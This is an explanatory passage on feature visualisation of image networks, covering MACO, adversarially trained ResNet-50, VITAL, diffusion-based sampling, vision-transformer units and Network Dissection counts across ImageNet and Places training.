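A Fourier transform splits an image into waves. Along one dimension, a wave of frequency k is

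r cos(kx + φ)

where the magnitude r is the strength of the wave and the phase φ is its position. MACO fixes r for every wave and searches only over φ:

1. Take the Fourier transform of many photographs and average the magnitude at each frequency. This needs doing only once.
2. Combine these magnitudes with a set of phases and reverse the transform to get an image.
3. Cut out a random region, on average about a quarter of the image, enlarge it and add a little noise.
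4. Feed the result to the network and compute the gradient of the chosen activation with respect to the phases.
5. Adjust the phases and return to step 2, for 256 steps in all.

Fel and colleagues chose phase because experiments on human vision indicate that people rely mainly on it to recognise objects. An edge appears where many waves line up, and the phases determine where that happens. MACO can also add a transparency mask, which fades the parts of the image that received little gradient during the run.

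Because of this constraint, the overall share of fine texture in a MACO image is not evidence about the unit. Suppose again that a unit has weight 1 on a coarse pattern and 3 on a fine one, and that a typical photograph contains the two in amounts 1 and 0.01. MACO's image for this unit would contain the patterns in the photograph's amounts, and so would its image for a unit with a weight of 300 on the fine pattern. Only the arrangement of the patterns could differ between the two images.

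### Whether the new images are better

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the standard frequency-space method and with plain pixel optimisation, using 500 logits of ResNetV2, a revised version of ResNet:

| Measure | MACO | Frequency space | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility score (lower is better) | 1,248 | 1,837 | 1,933 |
| FID (lower is better) | 313 | 318 | 346 |
| Share that VGG-16 recognises | 90% | 20% | not given |
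| Share that Xception recognises | 97% | 64% | not given |

The plausibility score measures how far a visualisation is from real photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers. FID compares whole collections of images, here using the activations of Inception-V3. On FID, MACO is less than 2% better than the standard method. MACO's clearest gain is in the recognition rates. Six other classifiers, including Xception, had to name the class from the image, and all six did much better with MACO.

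Fel and colleagues also removed MACO's components one after another, this time on FlexiViT, a vision transformer:

| Version | Plausibility score | FID | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MACO | 572 | 211 | 5.12 |
| Without the transparency mask | 618 | 208 | 5.05 |
| Also without random crops | 680 | 299 | 8.18 |
| Also without noise | 707 | 325 | 11.7 |
| Frequency space | 673 | 259 | 3.22 |
| Frequency space without transformations | 736 | 313 | 12.4 |

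The images that raise the logit most are the least natural. A clear MACO image is therefore far from what its unit responds to most strongly. But a less natural image does not always raise the logit more. With its usual transformations, the frequency-space method produces images that are less natural than MACO's and also raise the logit less.

Fel and colleagues tested whether the images help people. They recruited 191 participants online and analysed the answers of 174, after excluding 17 who scored significantly below chance. Each trial showed two copies of the same photograph, each with a square covering a different part. One square covered the part that mattered most for a given logit, and the other covered a different object or another part of the same one. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the logit more. As a guide, some saw MACO images, with or without the transparency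 mask, and some saw standard frequency-space images. Others had no guide. All participants judged logits from VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, in 57 trials.

Both MACO groups did significantly better than the group that saw no visualisations. Their odds of a correct answer were about 2.0 times as high with the mask and 2.5 times as high without it. The group that saw the standard images did not do significantly better. Those images may still have helped a little, since the published differences between groups imply odds about 1.3 times as high, but that advantage is too small to distinguish from chance in this study.

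The study does not report separately how much each kind of image helped on ResNet-50. The analysis assumed that each kind helped equally on all three networks, because letting the benefit vary did not improve the statistical model enough to justify the added complexity. Participants did about as well on ResNet-50 as on VGG-16, and worse on the transformer. But these averages include people who saw no visualisations, so they partly reflect how easy it was to guess from the photographs alone. In a pilot where the less important square often fell on the background, people without any visualisation got 83% right.

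Fel and colleagues warn that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation. A visualisation may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal something odd about a network, such as its reliance on a misleading cue. Suppose a ResNet-50 had learned to recognise a class by the fine pattern that one camera's sensor leaves on its photographs. MACO would keep that pattern about as faint as it is in ordinary photographs, so a viewer could easily miss it.

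### Adversarial training

Changing the weights can also produce clear images, with the design and the visualisation settings left as they were. Ordinary training looks for weights that minimise the average loss L(x, y), which is high when the network gives photograph x a low probability of belonging to its correct class y. Adversarial training minimises

average of [ max L(x + δ, y) over all changes δ of size at most ε ]

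For each photograph, the procedure first searches for the small change δ that raises the loss most. It then adjusts the weights so that the network does better on the altered photograph. Researchers call a network trained this way robust.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues compared standard and robust versions of ResNet-50. They trained on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dogs, birds and insects, and got nearly identical results on the full ImageNet. They maximised the activation of single units in the layer before the logits, starting from photographs or noise, without penalising unnatural images or applying random transformations.

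For the standard network, the result often still looked like the starting image or contained patterns that were hard to make out. The robust network gave recognisable features, such as stripes or red limbs. Each of its units produced the same feature from different starting images, and that feature also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most.

Both networks had skip connections, and the visualisation settings were the same, so the difference must come from training. Skip connections may contribute to the noise, but they do not make it inevitable. Engstrom and colleagues also visualised a standard VGG-16 with random shifts and rotations, because they found its images the best among standard modern networks. They judged by eye that these images were still less recognisable than those of the robust ResNet-50, which were made without shifts or rotations.

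Nakano made the same substitution in style transfer, changing only the weights of ResNet-50. The results improved greatly and looked about as good as those from VGG-19, though noisier on close inspection. Nakano tuned the settings for each image and picked the best results by hand. The VGG-19 also used average-pooling instead of max-pooling, which may explain some of the remaining difference in noise.

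If robustness makes ResNet-50 work, VGG might work because it is robust already. Nakano doubted this, since published tests found VGG only slightly more robust than ResNet, and AlexNet more robust than either. In a reply printed with Nakano's article, Ilyas and colleagues argued that what matters is the robustness of the layers that style transfer uses, not of the final prediction. They measured it as

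R(f) = (largest change in layer f after a small change to an image) / (usual difference in layer f between two images)

with both quantities averaged over many images. A low value means a robust layer. The first few layers of VGG and AlexNet turned out to be almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Style transfer worked with those layers and failed with the later, less robust ones alone.

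This is a correlation across a handful of layers, but it fits the experiments on skip connections. Wang and colleagues point out that VGG transfers style nearly as well with random weights, so its advantage cannot depend on what it learned from photographs. A layer may be robust because of its design, and adversarial training may make up for a design that doesn't make the layer robust. Measuring R(f) in random networks with and without skip connections would test this.

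### Clearer pictures or different features

Engstrom and colleagues favour the view that adversarial training leads a network to learn different features, rather than making the same features easier to see. They call robustness a prior on the features a network learns, whereas the usual priors act on the image.

A small calculation shows why adversarial training should change the features. Suppose that photographs of a class contain a coarse pattern in amount 1 and a fine pattern in amount 0.01, and that either is enough to identify the class. To add 1 to the logit, the network needs a weight of 1 on the coarse pattern or 100 on the fine one. If an adversary removes 0.02 of the coarse pattern, its contribution falls from 1 to 0.98, but removing the same amount of the fine pattern changes its contribution from 1 to −1. Adversarial training therefore discourages the network from using the fine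 pattern, even though it identifies the class in unaltered photographs.

Measurements support this. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) found that robust networks rely on larger structures than standard networks do, and less on fine textures. Robust networks also tend to be somewhat less accurate on ordinary photographs, as one would expect if they do not use some helpful cues.

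Engstrom and colleagues also tried altering one photograph to produce the same activations as another in the layer before the logits. With the standard ResNet-50, they could nearly match the activations while the photograph looked almost unchanged. With the robust version, they had to alter it heavily, and it came to resemble the target photograph. The two networks thus treat different pairs of images as similar, which suggests that they differ in more than how easy they are to visualise.

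An interpretation of a unit in the robust ResNet-50 is therefore evidence about that network, and does not automatically apply to the standard one. The two networks probably share some features, but the clear pictures do not show which. To check whether an interpretation carries over, a researcher could look for a unit in the standard network whose activations correlate highly with those of the robust unit, and then check that it responds to the same photographs.

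A standard ResNet-50 responds to fine patterns that people find meaningless, which makes it vulnerable to adversarial examples. These patterns can appear as noise in a visualisation. A prior that removes them makes the image easier to read, but also removes part of what excites the unit.

### Matching the statistics of photographs

More recent methods keep the standard network and supply more information about real photographs. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces activation maximisation with a search for an image whose activations, in several layers, have the same distribution as those of reference photographs. For a logit, the references are random photographs of the class, and for a unit inside the network, they are the patches of photographs most relevant to it.

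A channel's distribution is the set of its activations, regardless of where they occur. Suppose a channel has the activations (0.2, 5, 4, 6) at four positions in the computed image and (0, 1, 7, 0) in a reference photograph. VITAL sorts both lists and pairs the values by rank, which gives the four positions the targets (0, 1, 0, 7). The next gradient step pushes the 5 and the 4 down and the 6 up. Three strong responses turn into one, which is how the method avoids the repeated motifs that crowd ordinary visualisations of ResNet-50. The number of objects in the picture therefore reflects the reference photographs and is no longer evidence about the unit.

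Matching all activations would add irrelevant content to visualisations of inner units. For example, photographs that excite a beak detector often also show grass, which the method would reproduce. Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit's response. They compute this estimate by tracing the response backwards through the network.

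They report these results for class images from ResNet-50:

| Method | ResNet-50 names the intended class | CLIP names the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency space | 21% | 7% |
| MACO | 29% | 13% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 30% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 67% |
| Real photographs | not given | 69% |

DeepInversion is an earlier method that combines maximising the logit with matching simpler statistics of the activations. CLIP is a separate model trained to match pictures with captions, so it provides a check from outside the network under study.

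MACO's poor score here is hard to reconcile with the results of Fel and colleagues, in which six other classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of its images. The two tests used different versions of ResNet, and Fel and colleagues made images 512 pixels wide, compared with 224 in this table. A method's score evidently depends a good deal on how someone runs it, and a comparison by the inventors of a rival method deserves some caution, whichever method it favours.

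Görgün and colleagues also asked 58 people to rate how well images matched a class name and how well images of inner units matched photographs that excite those units, and to describe class images in their own words. VITAL did best in all three tasks. Its images often look like paintings, and the method still fails on complicated spatial arrangements, but people can usually tell what the images show.

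Recognisability is a weak test of VITAL, however, because an image built from the statistics of dog photographs will tend to look like a dog, even if the logit depends mostly on something else in those photographs. Style transfer adds to this concern because it also matches statistics of activations, and it succeeds with a VGG network that has random weights. Running VITAL on an untrained ResNet-50 with the same references would show how much of the resemblance to a dog comes from the photographs alone.

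### Sampling from a diffusion model

Zhou and colleagues class both MACO and VITAL as activation maximisation, so their objection that a single optimised image may be untypical applies to both. Their alternative, EnergyDPS, draws many images, each with a probability proportional to

p(x) × exp(β × a(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of the image under a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture in many small steps. The activation a(x) steers those steps with strength β. Zhou and colleagues visualise features found by a relative of the sparse autoencoder, rather than single neurons.

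Suppose 90% of natural images give a feature an activation of 0, 9% give it an activation of 1, and 1% give it an activation of 3. With β = 1, these three groups make up 67%, 18% and 15% of the samples. With β = 2, they make up 16%, 12% and 72%. Activation maximisation would show only the third group. Collecting every photograph with an activation above 0.5 would give nine weak examples for each strong one. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for a given average activation, their formula stays as close as possible to the distribution of natural images. They demonstrate the method on DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, so we don't yet know how well it works on ResNet-50.

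A diffusion model is a much stronger prior than a fixed spectrum, and Görgün and colleagues warn that such models may add their own artefacts. EnergyDPS users can partly check for this by setting β to zero, which produces the diffusion model's images without any influence from the feature. Anything that becomes more common as β rises is at least associated with the feature.

Something that appears more often in the sampled images as β rises need not be what the feature detects. Suppose a feature responds only to birds, grass appears in 20% of all natural images, and 90% of bird pictures include grass. The formula gives equal weight to bird pictures with and without grass, so 90% of the sampled bird pictures will still contain it. As β rises, the share of images with grass climbs from 20% towards 90%, although grass has no effect on the feature. Dataset examples have the same ambiguity, and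 in this case a researcher could resolve it by removing the grass from a sampled image and measuring the activation again.

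## Vision transformers: the result depends on which part is visualised

ResNet-50 gave noisy or clear images depending on the settings and the training. With vision transformers, the choice of unit also matters, because each block contains several kinds of unit and activation maximisation works much better on some than on others.

### Patches, attention and the feed-forward layer

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. *Vision Transformer Visualization* (Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard design, ViT-B/16, which divides an image 224 pixels wide into 14 rows of 14 patches, each 16 pixels wide. A set of 768 filters, each as large as a patch, turns every patch into a list of 768 numbers called a token. The network adds numbers to each token to encode the patch's position, and puts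 an extra token, the class token, at the start of the sequence. The tokens then pass through 12 blocks, and the network computes the logits from the class token.

Each block has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between patches. From every token it computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. How much patch i takes from patch j depends on how well i's query matches j's key:

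share of patch j = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the lists, and the sum runs over all patches. Patch i receives the values of all patches, each multiplied by its share. With only two patches and scaled matches of 2 and 0, patch i would take 88% from the first and 12% from the second. A block runs several of these calculations, called heads, side by side.

The second part, the feed-forward layer, processes each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies GELU (a smooth variant of ReLU) to each, and compresses the result back to 768. Both parts have skip connections, like the blocks of ResNet-50.

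In a vision transformer, any patch can take information from any other, so even a unit in the first block has the whole image as its receptive field. The conv5 neurons of AlexNet have smaller receptive fields. Each entry in a token has one value per patch, and these values form a 14 by 14 map, so an entry corresponds to a channel in a convolutional network.

### Readable and unreadable parts

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, visualised units in 38 transformer models. They maximised a unit's total activation over all patches, with a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. At each of 400 steps, they used eight copies of the image, shifted by up to 32 pixels, recoloured at random and covered with noise that faded during the run.

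The method failed on keys, queries and values. High-frequency patterns dominated the images, and early layers looked much like deep ones. The method worked on the 3,072 units inside the feed-forward layer, measured after GELU. For example, the image for one unit in layer 5 looked like gravel. The photograph that activated this unit most showed a lizard on a pebbly road, and the unit was active on the pebbles but not on the lizard.

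Someone who had visualised only the keys might have concluded that transformers contain nothing readable. The same problem, in a milder form, may affect Zhu and Cangelosi's comparison, which found the transformer's images more diffuse than those of three convolutional networks. For inner layers, they visualised the 768 numbers that pass from block to block rather than the 3,072 inside the feed-forward layer. They suggest that larger models form more abstract features, but their choice of unit could also have made the inner layers harder to read. That choice cannot explain why the transformer's class images were diffuse too, because a logit is the same kind of unit in every network.

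### Why the feed-forward layer is easier to read

Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the network has more than 768 features to represent. Each entry in a 768-wide list would then have to represent several features, and its visualisation would mix them together. The feed-forward layer is four times as wide, so it could keep features separate. They did not test this hypothesis, for instance by training transformers with narrower feed-forward layers.

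The paper's failed examples only partly support the packing explanation. Visualisations of the inputs to the attention layers were roughly readable in early blocks and unreadable in deeper ones, which the paper attributes to early blocks having fewer features to store. But the images for keys, queries and values were unreadable even in early blocks, where packing should be mild.

The mathematics of attention suggests another explanation. Attention uses queries and keys only through their dot product, which does not change if both are rotated in the same way. For example, the query (5, 0) and the key (5, 10) have a dot product of 25. One rotation turns them into (3, −4) and (11, 2), whose dot product is also 33 − 8 = 25. A network with rotated queries and keys would classify every photograph exactly as before, but the first entry of its keys would have a different visualisation. The design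 therefore gives no special meaning to any single entry. The same is true of values, because the next step is a linear map that can undo the rotation. GELU, by contrast, acts on each of the 3,072 numbers separately, so rotating them would change the output. This encourages features to line up with single units.

The packing and rotation explanations predict different results. If width explains the difference, a transformer with a feed-forward layer only 768 wide should give images about as bad as those for the keys. If GELU explains it, images for the narrow layer should stay fairly readable, while images for random directions in the ordinary 3,072-wide layer should look much worse than those for its single units.

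Later evidence fits both explanations. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the 768 numbers that pass between blocks. The researchers rated 640 examples per layer without knowing which were autoencoder features and which were single entries, and 16 people from outside the field also gave ratings. Both groups found the features easier to interpret than the single entries in every layer. The raters saw dataset examples, not computed images, so the result does not depend on a prior. But an autoencoder would help whether the entries were overcrowded or merely rotated. Ratings were lowest in the middle layers, where some features responded to things like the gap between two objects. If packing simply got worse with depth, one might expect the lowest ratings in the deepest layers.

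### Textures before objects, without growing receptive fields

Visualisations of the feed-forward layers progress as they do in AlexNet, from edges and textures in early blocks to parts of objects in later blocks and whole objects in the last ones. Small receptive fields in the early layers partly explain this order in AlexNet, but transformers do not have that limit.

Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, confirmed the order without computing any images. They studied four transformers with the same design but different training, and used a method that labels each neuron with the word that best fits the photographs exciting it. The method drew on about 113,000 photographs and 20,000 common English words, and they kept only the better-fitting labels, a little over 300 per layer. Colours were the largest category in the first layer and had almost vanished by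 the last, where objects, animals and plants were much more common. The number of different labels also roughly doubled from the first layer, where 19 neurons in the transformer trained on class labels shared the label "green".

The labels are probably cruder for early layers than for late ones. The method matches words to whole photographs, but an early unit may respond to a single patch, and common English words describe colours better than corners. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* examined the most active patches as well as whole photographs, and labelled 6,600 features by hand. It also found colours and lines in early layers and objects in later ones. The second layer contained curve detectors that together covered all angles, much like those in Inception-V1.

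One of their first-layer features responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner falls inside a single patch. Random shifts suppress patterns that depend on alignment with the patch grid, so they would hide this real property of the feature.

*Vision Transformer Visualization* gives a different account of the first layer, reporting that a single filter 16 pixels wide can respond to elephants and fish because it is much larger than the first filters of most convolutional networks. The evidence is weak, because the pictures are made by multiplying a photograph's pixels by the filter's weights, so the outline of an elephant in them comes from the photograph. As in AlexNet's first layer, the image that activates such a filter most strongly is a copy of the filter itself.

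Textures can come before objects even without a growing receptive field. A growing receptive field may still contribute in AlexNet, and transformers also have one to some extent. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured which pixels actually influence a position in each layer. In the lower layers of a transformer, this area was larger than in a ResNet but still centred on the position's own patch. It became much more global about halfway through the network. In the lowest layers, some attention heads drew mainly on nearby patches and others on distant ones, while in the highest layers all heads drew on patches from a wide area.

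The transformer learns this local behaviour from data. Two large models trained on 300 million photographs had local heads in their lowest layers. The same designs trained only on ImageNet did not, and were much less accurate. If the early layers of the ImageNet-only versions still produced textures, the area a unit draws on could not be the main cause of the textures, and the number of processing steps would be a better candidate, as it was for VGG-16.

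### Similar layers, different pictures

The layers of a transformer are also much more alike than those of a ResNet. Raghu and colleagues measured this with centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For each layer, they tabulated how similar the activations are for every pair of photographs. To compare two layers, they centred the two tables and took the cosine of the angle between them. A score of 1 means both layers treat the same pairs of photographs as similar. The score doesn't change if the activations are rotated, so it avoids the difficulty with single keys and queries.

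In the transformers, low and high layers had high similarity scores with each other, whereas the ResNets' layers fell into distinct stages. To find the cause, Raghu and colleagues trained transformers without the skip connections in one block. The layers before that block then had very little in common with the layers after it, and accuracy fell by 4% when the block was in the middle of the network.

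The similarity between tokens in different blocks is compatible with the change from textures to objects. Suppose a token is a vector of length 10, and each of 12 blocks adds a vector of length 2 at right angles to the original and all earlier additions. The final token has a length of √(100 + 48) = 12.2, and the cosine of its angle with the original is 0.82. The token has changed little overall, even though every block added something new. Units inside the feed-forward layer help to compute these additions, so their images can differ greatly between blocks whose tokens are similar.

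The skip connections affect the 768 numbers themselves more directly. Ghiasi and colleagues point out that an entry's activation in one layer can carry over to the same entry in the next, so its images in the two layers may look alike. Finding the same motif in layers 4 and 5 is therefore hardly independent confirmation that either reading is right.

The CKA results are also another reason not to compare layers by number. The lower half of a ResNet resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a transformer, and the top third of the transformer did not closely resemble any part of the ResNet.

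Before the last block, a unit is active mainly near the patches that contain what it responds to. Ghiasi and colleagues found that activity in the last block spreads almost evenly across the image, which affects that block's visualisations. They also applied the final classifier, which normally reads the class token, to single patches. It was still right for 75.75% of validation photographs on average, against 84.20% with the class token. Raghu and colleagues, by contrast, found that the final tokens still resembled their own patches, and that classifiers trained on single tokens did poorly. The two teams used different models and tests, and a token could hold information about both its own patch and the whole image.

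If activity spreads this way, one shopping trolley could be enough to excite a trolley unit at every patch in the last block, so repeating a motif there may no longer raise a unit's total. A less crowded image from the last block could therefore come from how the network pools information just before classifying the photograph.

### Testing a reading about backgrounds

Ghiasi and colleagues noticed that visualisations of transformers had better backgrounds than those of convolutional networks. One unit in layer 6 seemed to detect grass together with snow. In the photograph that activated it most, it responded to the ground and not to the wolf. This suggested that transformers use backgrounds more than convolutional networks do, and the researchers tested the idea on photographs.

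Some of ImageNet's training photographs come with rectangular boxes marking the objects in them. Ghiasi and colleagues blanked out either the inside of the boxes or everything outside them, and counted how often the correct class was among a network's top five predictions. The scores below are percentages of each network's accuracy on the complete photographs.

| Network | Only foreground visible | Only background visible |
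|---|---|---|
| ViT-B16 | 95.64 | 31.59 |
| ViT-B32 | 93.91 | 28.10 |
| ViT-L16 | 96.18 | 33.69 |
| ViT-L32 | 93.89 | 31.07 |
| ResNet-50 | 89.69 | 18.69 |
| ResNet-152 | 90.74 | 19.68 |
| DenseNet121 | 89.58 | 17.53 |
| MobileNetV2 | 86.84 | 15.94 |

Every transformer did better than every convolutional network when only the background was visible. The gap was similar when only the top guess counted, with ViT-B16 scoring 16.98 and ResNet-50 scoring 9.25. This is much better evidence than the visualisations because it comes from real photographs and involves no prior. It confirms that the transformers can get more information about an object's class from its surroundings.

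The foreground scores are harder to interpret because a rectangular box never fits an animal exactly. Even an oval object that touches all four sides of its box leaves 21% of the box as background. Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge that this leftover background may explain some of the transformers' advantage here. The problem is smaller when the box is blanked out, since that usually removes the whole object, though the hole still reveals the object's size and proportions.

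The blank areas are another confound. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) showed that blacking out pixels can bias a network's predictions. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces the paper's example of a flatworm photograph. When parts of the photograph were masked, ResNet-50 labelled it a crossword or a jigsaw puzzle, apparently because of the mask's pattern. A small transformer kept the right label or chose a reasonable one. ResNet-50 scored lower in both conditions, as one would expect if blank rectangles confuse it. Covering equally large areas that contain neither the object nor an informative background would show how much the mask alone lowers accuracy.

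The networks may also have been trained on these photographs, and a network that had memorised a particular meadow could classify the image correctly from the meadow alone. Repeating the test on new photographs would rule this out.

Even a perfect version of the test would concern the whole network, so it would not show that the layer 6 unit detects grass and snow, or that the network uses this unit to classify wolves. Testing those claims would require varying the ground in photographs while recording the unit's activation, then switching the unit off to see which predictions change.

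In a second test, Ghiasi and colleagues filtered the fine detail out of ImageNet photographs, and accuracy fell sharply for ResNets but much less for transformers. A transformer's class images can therefore contain an excess of fine texture, which led Fel and colleagues to develop MACO, even though the transformer does not need that texture to recognise photographs.

### A control with random weights

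In *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025), Ramtoula, Lajoie and colleagues used Ghiasi and colleagues' method to compare five models with the same basic design, ViT-B. One was trained on class labels (ImageNet-21K), one on captions (CLIP), one on images alone (DINOv2), one to fill in hidden patches (MAE) and one to outline regions (SAM). Ramtoula and colleagues chose the neurons at random, which avoids the bias of showing only the most legible ones.

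Most early layers gave simple patterns in all five models. In later layers, the paper describes the images from ImageNet-21K, MAE and SAM as textures, those from CLIP as recognisable things, and those from DINOv2 as complex abstract shapes. The visualisations used a learning rate of 1.0 for CLIP and MAE and 0.1 for the other three models. This difference alone can't explain the grouping, since MAE's images resembled those from ImageNet-21K and SAM, which had the lower rate. DINOv2 also uses patches 14 pixels wide instead of 16.

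They added a sixth model with random weights to check whether the patterns came from learning. Anything that appears in its images must come from the design, the settings or the random weights. If trained models show the same pattern just as strongly, the pattern is not evidence of what they detect. A pattern that appears only in the trained models depends on their learned weights.

Ramtoula and colleagues show the images side by side but do not measure how much they have in common. One could start by measuring the patch grid. When Zhu and Cangelosi slightly altered photographs to make networks misclassify them, the alterations for the transformer had a grid-like pattern that those for ResNet50V2 lacked. One could calculate what share of a visualisation's contrast repeats every 16 pixels, the patch width in ViT-B/16. If the share were 6% in a trained ViT-B/16 and 5% in the random one, most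 of the grid pattern would appear without training.

Such a subtraction is only approximate, because design and learning can interact. A random network may also have much weaker activations, so the same penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels would have more influence and make its images smoother. The control would then understate how much texture the design contributes. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer would give a closer comparison, because it destroys what the network learned but keeps the sizes of the weights.

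## One design trained on different images: objects, places, captions and tissue

AlexNet, VGG-16 and the standard ResNet-50 were all trained on ImageNet, so comparing them can't show how much a visualisation depends on the training images. Researchers can test this by training the same design on different sets of images.

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) gave early examples in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog. They chose a layer and altered a photograph step by step to strengthen whatever that layer already responded to. A network trained mostly on animals turned clouds into creatures such as a "dog-fish" and a "camel-bird". An Inception-V1 trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, produced elaborate architecture.

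The contrast fits the training sets but does not isolate their effect, because the starting images also differed. The animal pictures began as photographs of clouds, while the pictures of buildings began as random noise that the researchers repeatedly enlarged during the run. The starting image clearly matters, because in other examples from the post, towers tended to appear along horizons, and birds and insects in images of leaves.

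### Dumbbells with arms

The post also shows images computed from noise for the class "dumbbell". The dumbbells in them have a weightlifter's muscular arm attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues guessed that the network might never have been trained on an image of a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

The arm could appear even if many training photographs lacked one. Training strengthens whatever helps to predict the label, whether or not it belongs to the object. A cue's evidence for a class can be written as

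evidence = log (frequency in the class / frequency elsewhere)

Suppose arms appear in 80% of dumbbell photographs and 10% of other photographs, while the shape of a dumbbell is visible in 90% of dumbbell photographs and 1% of the others. An arm then adds log 8 = 2.1 to the evidence for a dumbbell, and the shape adds log 90 = 4.5. A classifier that sums the two as independent evidence gives a bare dumbbell a score of 4.5 and a dumbbell with an arm 6.6, so activation maximisation draws both. If arms appeared in 80% of the other photographs too, an arm would add log 1 = 0, and drawing one would not raise the score.

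Google's researchers did not report removing the arm from real photographs to see whether the logit fell, but Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar test on a captioning network. They computed images that would make the network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches and trees without any birds. When they edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the network's caption still mentioned a bird. The visualisation had correctly shown that the caption depended on branches, although the fault could lie in the part of the network that writes the sentences rather than the part that processes the image.

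### Objects that identify scenes

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, made a more controlled comparison of two networks with the AlexNet design, using dataset examples instead of computed images. One network was trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object from 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, and the other to recognise 205 kinds of scene from 2.4 million Places photographs.

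They ran about 200,000 photographs through both networks, roughly half of objects and half of scenes, and picked the 100 that activated each layer most strongly. At the second pooling step, object photographs made up 55% of the top 100 for the ImageNet network and 47% for the Places network. In fc7, the shares were 78% and 24%. An interpretation of an early unit is therefore more likely than one of a late unit to hold when the training images change.

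The researchers also estimated how much of the image each unit uses by covering small patches of photographs and recording the change in activation. The estimated region was about 70 pixels wide for units at the last pooling step of the ImageNet network and 72 for those in the Places network, so region size is unlikely to explain differences in what these units respond to.

Online workers then looked at the 60 image regions that excited each unit most and described what they had in common. At the last pooling step, the Places network had 15 units for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps, while the ImageNet network had 15 for dogs and several more for parts of dogs. The Places network had more object units than the ImageNet network, even though its labels named only scenes. *Places* (2016) reports a similar contrast, with units for the heads of dogs and people in the ImageNet network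 and units for beds, chairs and buildings in the Places network.

The number of units per object correlated more strongly with how well the object distinguishes scenes than with how common it is. The correlation was 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which the object was the most informative clue, but only 0.54 with how often the object appears in a set of labelled scenes. The evidence formula predicts this, since an object found in every kind of room does not help to tell rooms apart.

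A test on single photographs supports this. The researchers removed objects from each photograph one at a time, always choosing the object whose removal least lowered the score for the correct scene, until the network misclassified the photograph. For bedrooms, the last version classified correctly contained the bed in 87% of cases but the wall in only 28%.

### Counting units with labelled photographs

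Descriptions by workers are slow to collect and depend on who is looking. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced them with an automatic test based on photographs in which people had already outlined and named the contents. The collection covers 1,197 concepts, divided into objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. The test has four steps:

1. Run every photograph through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
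2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge the activation maps to the size of the photographs and mark the areas above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked areas with the outlines of each concept.

The score is the overlap between the two areas divided by their combined area:

score = (pixels in both) / (pixels in either)

A unit counts as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score exceeds 0.04. The test uses no computed images, so the result doesn't depend on any prior or optimisation setting.

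Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, give the counts of object detectors in the last convolutional layer:

| Network | Training photographs | Units that detect an object | Different objects detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet-152 | Places | 774 | 84 |

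In AlexNet, the share of this layer's 256 units that detect objects rises from 19% with ImageNet to 32% with Places. Dogs are the most common object in both ImageNet networks. In the Places networks, the most common object is water for AlexNet and aeroplanes for ResNet-152. The counts confirm that the two training sets produce different units. They only partly support the more general claim that scene photographs produce more object detectors, because ResNet-152 has fewer of them with Places than with ImageNet, though they cover more objects.

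The count of different objects probably understates the variety in the ImageNet networks. ImageNet has many classes for breeds of dog, but a unit for spaniels and a unit for terriers would both match "dog" and count as one object.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same method, checks the automatic labels against human descriptions for an AlexNet trained on Places. People could describe 194 of the 256 units in conv5, of which 114 detected objects, 23 textures, 21 scenes, 16 parts, 12 colours and 8 materials. In conv1 they could describe 57 of 96 units, and all but two of these detected colours or textures. Raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for the describable conv5 units, compared with 91% of the human ones. For conv1 they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, so the method is least reliable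 for the simplest units.

### How much a match means

The threshold of 0.04 is easy to reach. If a unit marks one million pixels, dogs cover two million and the two areas share 200,000, the score is 0.2/2.8 = 0.07, so the unit would count as a dog detector even though 80% of what it marks is not dog.

*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) examines the units that scored highest for "bus" in an Inception-V1 trained on ImageNet, an Inception-V1 trained on Places and a VGG-16 trained on Places. The 2014 study had required at least 75% of a unit's top images to fit its label. None of the three bus units reached that level, and the figure for the ImageNet-trained unit was zero.

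So "detector" is too strong a word for many of these units. The comparison between training sets is less affected because the same test was applied to both networks. Bau and colleagues also found that using a different threshold changed the counts but not the ranking of the networks.

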